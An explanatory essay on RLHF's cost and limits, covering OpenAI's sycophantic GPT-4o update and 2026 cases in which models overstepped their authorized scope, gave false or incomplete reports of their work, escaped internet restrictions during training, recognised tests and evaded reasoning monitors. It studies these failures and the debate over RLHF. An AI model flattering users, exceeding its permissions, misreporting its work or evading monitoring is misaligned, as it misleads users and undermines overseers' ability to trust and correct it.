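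Giving more weight to a reasonable signal, such as user feedback, can push a model toward flattery. Suppose, as an invented example, that a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 20% of the reward and the main signal the rest, the frank answer gets the higher reward, 0.84 to 0.74. If user feedback makes up 40%, the flattering answer gets the higher reward, 0.78 to 0.68, even though neither signal has changed.

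The update did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but its release process did not include a test for it. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

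OpenAI saw the problem after only two days of wider use. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update was in use for up to five days, when, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

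OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, but it also made later releases more demanding. It added tests for flattery, promised to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability even when user tests looked good, and planned an additional trial phase for some models. In Leike's terms, these measures raise the development and time-to-deployment taxes on every later update, though OpenAI didn't estimate by how much.

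The explanation comes from OpenAI itself, which wrote it within a week and called it an early assessment. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI did not report removing them one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the flattery the thumbs signal caused. The problem also differed from the one Wen and colleagues studied. Users could tell whether they liked a reply and didn't need more time to understand it, but OpenAI also wanted replies that were good for them, which is harder to judge from a single message.

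### GPT-6.1 Astra and the training pause, September 2026

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, part of its most advanced line of models, in October 2026. The model was meant to do long tasks in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, with little human supervision. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that on September 28 the company said it would not release the model as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and telling users what work it had done.

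In internal tests, the model sometimes acted without asking permission, used outside tools unsafely or gave false accounts of what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two safety evaluations. But Jain said that it was less likely to ease off when a task became difficult, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes OpenAI's choice as between a more persistent model and one that avoids unauthorized actions.

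This suggests that training had rewarded persistence, but Jain did not identify a reward that caused the problem, so the case is weaker evidence about human feedback than the GPT-4o update is. It is still relevant because a user who reads only the model's report may be pleased with work that the model did not do, or did by overstepping its limits.

Even the predecessor's record depended on the test. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. The UK AI Security Institute, however, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations, Mint reports. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or suppliers that the target relies on.)

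The training pause in the same month had a separate cause. On September 20, an internal research model that was supposed to work offline got around its internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. The company said the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

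*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that training resumed on October 1, so the pause lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI cut off the models' internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, which exposed several previously unknown flaws. The delay fits Leike's definition of a time-to-deployment tax only loosely, because OpenAI used the time mainly to contain its models rather than to train them to behave better.

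The delay to the release fits the definition better. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1. Customers waited 17 to 47 days past the planned October release for a new Astra model. That is about a fifth to a half of the three months in which Leike's team could do its whole tuning process. But GPT-6.2 is a different model, and OpenAI would have done some of the work on it anyway.

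The delay does not appear to have hurt OpenAI against its competitors. OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. If that is right, a leading developer can be delayed by a few weeks without falling behind, although Leike expected competition to make alignment taxes hard to bear.

The delay does not seem to have fully solved the problem. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. OpenAI's comparison is with GPT-6, however, and GPT-6.2 may well be better than GPT-6.1 in this respect.

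Longer delays may follow. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models were more capable but harder to control in internal tests, and that some might never reach the public. Anthropic said it had postponed a stage of pretraining to strengthen safety. Neither company has announced a general halt. A developer that withheld a finished model because it was hard to control would lose all the revenue the model could have earned.

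### Does RLHF hide failures?

Some critics think that RLHF has a large positive alignment tax in the long run. It trains a model to avoid behavior that people recognize as bad. If developers also measure alignment by counting such behavior, the result will improve even if other failures remain. They argue that with fewer visible problems to study, researchers may put less effort into finding the rest. They also argue that the tuned model is worth more to customers, which encourages companies to build more powerful models in which hidden failures would do more damage.

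Defenders reply that the right comparison is with the same models released without RLHF. By default, tuned models refuse to explain how to make anthrax or a bomb, and defenders attribute this largely to methods like RLHF. InstructGPT also scored about twice as high as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions. Defenders accept that the training is imperfect, that others can undo it and that it may not work on much stronger systems. But they argue that companies will build more capable models anyway, and that untuned models would behave worse.

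Part of the disagreement is that defenders compare how models behave, whereas critics ask how the technique changes AI's effect on society. One critic points out that developers could use human feedback to train either a program that removes spambots or a spambot that seems human and gets people to buy things, and thinks the spambot is easier to make. If so, better performance under RLHF would not mean that society was better off.

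A model can behave better on average while its remaining failures become harder to find. Wen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that RLHF can make failures harder to find. They found that people approved many more wrong answers after RLHF. But they compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, not with an untuned model. Their results count against the reinforcement step on two difficult tasks, but don't contradict the finding that tuned models generally behave better than untuned ones.

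The critics' prediction that people will stop looking for failures does not fit OpenAI's behavior very well. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added tests for the kind of failure it had missed, and in 2026 it withheld a model because of its own test results. But a list of known cases leaves out the failures nobody has found, so it will always make detection look more reliable than it is.

Detection also seems to be getting harder. In the results that Zvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in ordinary use. In October 2026, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. The Straits Times reports that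 OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified this. If such problems grow, developers will have to spend more on checking models, even if training them remains cheap.

### When people struggle to judge

Leike warned in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the InstructGPT method has limits, because "at some point more capable models can't be aligned with the same techniques." The warning applies in particular to models that can do hard tasks that people struggle to evaluate. At that point, making the existing process faster would not shorten the time needed to align a new model.

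Training a reward model on more comparisons reduces the effect of raters' random mistakes, because these tend to cancel out. But if raters consistently prefer a convincing wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the reward model learns that preference more accurately as comparisons are added. A developer can therefore spend ten times as much on labels and get a model that is better at being convincing.

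How soon a developer reaches the limit depends on the kind of human judgment it pays for. The people who wrote the answer key for the reading task could judge the answers because they had enough time. Programmers who wrote two or three simple tests missed errors that the benchmark's average of 34 tests per problem could catch. Developers can therefore extend the method to harder tasks by buying slower, more expert judgments, but doing so gives up some of the low cost that made the method attractive. Spending more on human judgment will not be enough for work that even experts can't check.

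The 2022 result involved much easier tasks, mostly requests such as a piece of writing or a list of ideas. Given the later failures, the claim that the cost of alignment fell sharply holds only for tasks like these, where approval is a good guide to what the developer wants. The failures do not refute the claim, because none suggests that InstructGPT's labelers were wrong to prefer its answers to GPT-3's. The GPT-4o update adds another limit, since people can approve of even an easily understood reply for the wrong reason.

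For harder tasks, Leike wants AI systems to help people evaluate the answers, but he wrote that the infrastructure to do this well was still under development. Wen and colleagues write that an AI system can help by dividing a task into parts, writing tests for a program, criticizing an answer or debating another system in front of a judge. They add that researchers had tested most of these methods without checking whether the methods catch subtle, misleading errors, which people most need help with.

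Leike writes that if alignment work can't keep up with more capable models, developers would have to slow down or pause AI progress, which he calls a very difficult coordination problem. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 avoided that problem because it was short and did not require competitors to agree.

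## Why the method took from 2017 to 2022

OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for its customers in January 2022, about 55 months after Christiano and colleagues published their work on Atari games and robots in June 2017. If OpenAI spent most of that time waiting for better pretrained models, the drop in the cost of alignment was largely a by-product of pretraining. Alignment researchers deserve more of the credit if the time went into learning how to use human feedback on language.

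| Period | Length | What OpenAI had at the end |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 to February 2019 | 20 months | GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters |
| February 2019 to May 2020 | 15 months | GPT-3, with up to 175 billion parameters |
| May 2020 to January 2022 | 20 months | InstructGPT as the default model |

Thirty-five of the 55 months had passed before OpenAI announced GPT-3. These are public dates, and OpenAI's researchers had each model somewhat earlier. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, it said the models had been in beta for more than a year, so some customers were using an early version by about January 2021. However, versions from that period had learned only from demonstrations.

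### The 2017 prototype

Christiano had been writing about training AI on human evaluations since 2015. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical because the evaluations were expensive. The Atari and robot results showed that it was practical for simple tasks, and he wanted to move to language next.

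In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who later introduced OpenAI's first GPT model, helped Christiano build a prototype. It used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a limited memory forward. The transformer, the design behind all the GPT models, had not yet come out. Christiano writes that the prototype "didn't look promising enough to scale up".

Christiano's mention of the prototype is the most direct evidence that using feedback on language required better models, but it is limited. He doesn't describe what the prototype did or how it fell short. A first attempt at reinforcement learning can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. When Rahtz rebuilt the 2017 system, even his simplest task worked in only one run out of three.

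Christiano had planned to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018, and says this was about 2.5 times too optimistic. The publication dates are consistent with his estimate. Ziegler and colleagues published the GPT-2 results in September 2019, 27 months after the Atari paper. Dividing 27 by 2.5 gives a planned duration of about 11 months, which would have ended in May 2018. The project therefore ran about 16 months over.

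Part of the delay came from building software. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, started a larger team in 2018 to tune language models. According to Christiano, the team had to build a lot of infrastructure for working with language models because OpenAI was developing GPT-2 at the same time. A team starting with a finished GPT-2 could have reused much of the software that came with it, so part of the engineering time was due to starting before the models were ready, though RLHF might have needed the rest anyway.

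Better models also need less human data. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, said in Dwarkesh Patel's May 2024 podcast episode *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that developers can get a weaker model to do almost anything with enough data, but each skill may take a lot of effort. A stronger model might do the right thing with no extra data. Early versions of ChatGPT produced false claims that they could send an email or call a taxi, and about 30 examples were enough to correct this, even for abilities the examples didn't mention. In 2017 a developer might have had to pay for many more examples.

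### Scaling models in order to use feedback

Dario Amodei, who was Christiano's manager at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, has made a stronger claim than Christiano. In a conversation among Anthropic's founders that the company published, he recalled that using RLHF on language models was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing ones "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". He gave a similar reason in 2019, when he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values.

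If Amodei is right, interest in human feedback was part of the reason GPT-2 and GPT-3 were built. People who wanted to use the method helped build the models it required, and without their interest GPT-3 might have come later.

"The whole reason" is too strong. In the same conversation, another founder said the safety team also studied scaling because forecasting AI progress would help people take safety seriously. The basic technique also had other origins. A commenter on Christiano's post claimed that GPT had begun as an alignment strategy. Someone replied that mainstream language researchers at Google had introduced the transformer, and that Radford had introduced generative pretraining at OpenAI with "no relationship to alignment", and the commenter agreed after looking into it. Amodei's account is more believable as an explanation of why OpenAI made the models so large so quickly than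 of why it had them at all.

His account also makes InstructGPT's cost harder to estimate. The estimate of $1.4–1.6 million treats GPT-3 as already paid for. If OpenAI built GPT-3 partly to align it, some of GPT-3's cost should count toward alignment. Nobody can say what the right share is, but even a tenth of GPT-3's $4 million hardware cost would add $400,000, about as much as the labelers cost.

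### Was it possible in 2019?

Schulman's views also provide some of the evidence that a long wait was avoidable. In December 2025 he said that, with full hindsight, a few people could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. GPT-3.5, the model underneath ChatGPT, finished training in early 2022, so knowing what to do would have saved roughly two to four years.

He had not thought so at the time. He told Patel that after GPT-2 he favored scaling but "wasn't quite sure yet" that language models would revolutionize everything, and that he moved his team to them only after GPT-3. The two statements are compatible because the first is about what was technically possible and the second is about what a well-informed researcher believed. OpenAI was waiting partly for proof that language models were worth the effort, which GPT-3 provided.

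In 2018 researchers had not yet worked out how large transformers improve with model size and training text, and OpenAI had not yet learned how closely it would have to work with its labelers. Choosing the right task also took time. Schulman recalled that the instruction models had to complete a text "in a nice or helpful way", which was too vague for both the model and the people labeling its answers. Labeling became easier with a chat assistant because people already had an idea of how a helpful robot should behave. A team in 2018 could have started with chat if it had known this.

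But Schulman's hypothetical team would still have had to train a strong model before tuning it. If he is right, the method was delayed because people in 2018 didn't know how to build such a model, rather than because they lacked the hardware.

The size of the preferred InstructGPT model seems to be a better argument that OpenAI didn't need to wait. It had 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI already had in February 2019. Ziegler and colleagues chose a smaller GPT-2, with 774 million parameters. Based on parameter count alone, OpenAI could have made a model as good as the small InstructGPT nearly three years earlier.

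Parameter count does not measure how much text each model was trained on. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of web text, roughly 10 billion tokens, and the small GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. It never reported how many times it repeated GPT-2's text during training, so the difference in total training may be smaller than these figures suggest, but the small GPT-3 was trained on far more varied material.

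The small InstructGPT also relied on a reward model with 6 billion parameters, four times as many as the largest GPT-2. At the rates measured in the summarization work, going down to 1.5 billion parameters means two halvings at 1.8 percentage points each, a loss of 3.6 points of accuracy. Winning those back with labels alone, at 1.1 points per doubling, would take nearly ten times as many:

$$2^{3.6/1.1} \approx 9.7$$

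Rates from judgments of summaries suggest that using GPT-2-sized models throughout would have raised OpenAI's bill for InstructGPT's labelers from a few hundred thousand dollars to a few million. Those rates may not hold for customers' requests, but an increase of that size would have weakened the claim that alignment was cheap.

OpenAI could also have trained the missing models earlier. Pretraining the small model and a base for its reward model, then doing all the tuning, takes about 168 petaflop/s-days, or about $185,000 at the price of GPT-3's hardware. Even if computing had cost twice as much in 2019, a company that went on to train GPT-3 could have afforded it. This supports Schulman's view that the money was available before the knowledge, at least for a model this small.

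### Twenty months with GPT-3

By May 2020, OpenAI had the pretrained models that InstructGPT was based on, so it didn't spend any of the remaining 20 months waiting for a larger one.

The researchers were still finishing the summarization project, which they published that September. Christiano describes the result as polished enough to seem ready for production. Some of his team then began applying the method to OpenAI's products, and Ryan Lowe eventually led a separate team doing this work. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Leike took over his team.

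Leike's nine months for collecting data, training and evaluating account for less than half of the period. If that work began when the summarization paper came out, about seven months remain. OpenAI has published no schedule for those months, but it also had to hire and screen labelers and collect realistic prompts, which could come only from customers. It opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020, then had to release early instruction models before customers wrote the kind of prompts it used for the final version.

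That sequence was hard to shorten. A team that had GPT-3 in 2017 would still have had to find customers, release a mediocre version and wait for people to use it. These months count as time spent developing the method and the product around it, even though a better pretrained model might have attracted customers faster.

### How many months were owed to models

A useful way to count the years is to ask how much sooner OpenAI would have released InstructGPT if it had already had GPT-3 in June 2017.

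| Estimate | Months spent waiting for models | Share of 55 months | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 11% | The wait ended when Irving started his team, taken here as January 2018 |
| Middle | 20 | 36% | The wait ended with GPT-2 |
| High | 35 | 64% | The wait ended with GPT-3, and earlier work saved no time afterwards |

The low estimate treats everything the team did from 2018 onward as work that RLHF on language would have required anyway. It could be too low or too high. Christiano says only that the larger team started in 2018, so the pause may have lasted closer to a year. He also doesn't say what he and Irving did between the prototype and the new team. If they were doing necessary preparation, the pause was shorter than six months.

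The high estimate is hard to believe because it requires that the experiments of 2018 to 2020 did nothing to speed up the last 20 months, even though the InstructGPT team built directly on them. If a team with GPT-3 in 2017 would have needed even a year for that earlier work, the wait falls from 35 months to 23.

That is close to the middle estimate, which overstates the wait for a good enough model by including the time Irving's team spent building software before GPT-2. It may also understate the wait, because it assumes that GPT-2 was good enough for everything that followed. That is doubtful for open-ended requests, which the 2019 experiments didn't test. A reasonable guess is that waiting for better models delayed the method by around 20 months. OpenAI spent most of the time between 2017 and 2022 on work that would have been necessary even with a better pretrained model.

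These estimates are of when OpenAI could have had InstructGPT, given the models it built. Schulman imagines a team with full hindsight, which would already know the results and could skip most of the 55 months, including most of the research on feedback. His view therefore doesn't help much in dividing the time between waiting and research, since it removes both.

### Did the research speed up commercial AI?

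If the early work on RLHF led to InstructGPT sooner, it may also have hastened the commercial race that followed. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano published a defense of the research in which he argued that it had little effect on business. In his view, training on good examples (imitation) works nearly as well as RLHF, other makeshift methods can fix many obvious problems, and someone would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially.

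Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where much of this discussion took place, disagreed in the comments. He wrote that RLHF was about the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. He had been arguing for two years that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models, and said that people who defended the research had denied this.

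Another early reaction supports part of his case. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short comment written when the work came out, recommended it even to people interested only in capabilities, because a model had matched GPT-3 with about a hundredth of the parameters. The result's commercial uses were already apparent at the time.

Christiano's best evidence on how well imitation could substitute for reinforcement learning came from two models that OpenAI sold to developers in 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 without reinforcement learning and text-davinci-003 with it, and the comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest difference. He thought ChatGPT's success owed less to reinforcement learning than to its conversational form, its ease of use and the fact that few people had noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3.

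One user in the thread, who worked with the models most days, saw the large jump between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, and a much less clear improvement after that. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small Turing tests and thought ChatGPT much better at dialogue on the day it came out. A third pointed out that text-davinci-002 and 003 shared a newer base model than the original GPT-3. Part of the jump that Habryka credited to RLHF therefore came from better pretraining.

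Text-davinci-002 is also a problematic example of imitation. Another commenter explained that OpenAI had trained it on the answers from its models that people rated highest. Commenters disagreed about whether this counts as reinforcement learning, but it still requires people to rate answers. InstructGPT gives a cleaner test of plain imitation because its SFT model learned only from labelers' demonstrations. Labelers preferred the full version to the SFT model 73% of the time.

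Schulman's account falls between the two positions. He told Patel that an outsider fine-tuning GPT-3.5 could have come "decently close" to ChatGPT, but not with a single round of training on human-written answers. People would have had to edit the model's own outputs over several rounds, a process he called "a bit more like RL". So Christiano is probably right that OpenAI could have done without the reinforcement learning step, but the substitute would still have needed much of the human feedback.

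In February 2023 Habryka thought he had new evidence from Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft had released in its Bing search engine, which behaved badly enough for him to call it "economically unviable". Another forum user guessed that Microsoft had trained it for a few months with supervised learning instead of RLHF. One commenter blamed poor training, noting that Sydney repeated itself in ways that better supervised models did not. Another offered a "pretty uninformed" guess that RLHF helps only modestly with giving good answers but more with avoiding bad ones. That would explain why tests on ordinary tasks show little difference while a company worried about its reputation sees a large one.

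Habryka argued that it was far from certain that someone else would have built an RLHF system if OpenAI had not. A year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, he said, and no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which makes his point somewhat stronger.

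Christiano replied that nobody needed RLHF commercially until later, and that Schulman would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and done "this or something else equally good". Schulman's later interview confirms the first claim but doesn't show what he would have done without the earlier papers. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and so was hardly an independent case.

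The dispute over the $10 billion was partly a misunderstanding. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, counting what companies such as Google and Microsoft spent internally. When Christiano saw how broad this total was, he was willing to accept that the $10 billion would add 2–5% to it. Another commenter thought the total was inflated, calculating that four large companies investing $50 billion each would have to hire about 55,000 people apiece.

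Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of very powerful AI. Christiano guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed such AI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka thought this money would go more directly toward building such systems than most AI investment, and estimated a delay of 8 to 16 weeks. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks by his estimate.

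Christiano's guess for his own work is much lower. In a footnote, he estimates that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, or perhaps a few days in total. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But he calls them wild guesses, and they cover only one person's contribution, so they can't be compared directly with Habryka's figure of weeks.

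Christiano also doubts that slowing commercial AI by leaving models hard to use would have made anyone safer. He argues that people would have underestimated what the models could do, then moved faster once they found out. He thinks most of the useful safety research will happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous, so extra time is less useful early than it is later. He compares the strategy to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

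One commenter replied that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they wouldn't have. The answer in the thread was that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner, and that the harm of an earlier date has to be weighed against the benefit. This is fair, but the more certain it is that RLHF was coming, the less its early development can have contributed to either safety or the AI race.

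The argument against the value of his work that Christiano finds most convincing is that researchers could have left RLHF for others to develop and worked in the meantime on approaches better suited to small models. He had developed RLHF partly as a first step toward methods, such as debate, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work. Most of these methods did not work well with GPT-3 and seem to have started working only with later models. He had expected interesting results from models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and says he was off by about two orders of magnitude.
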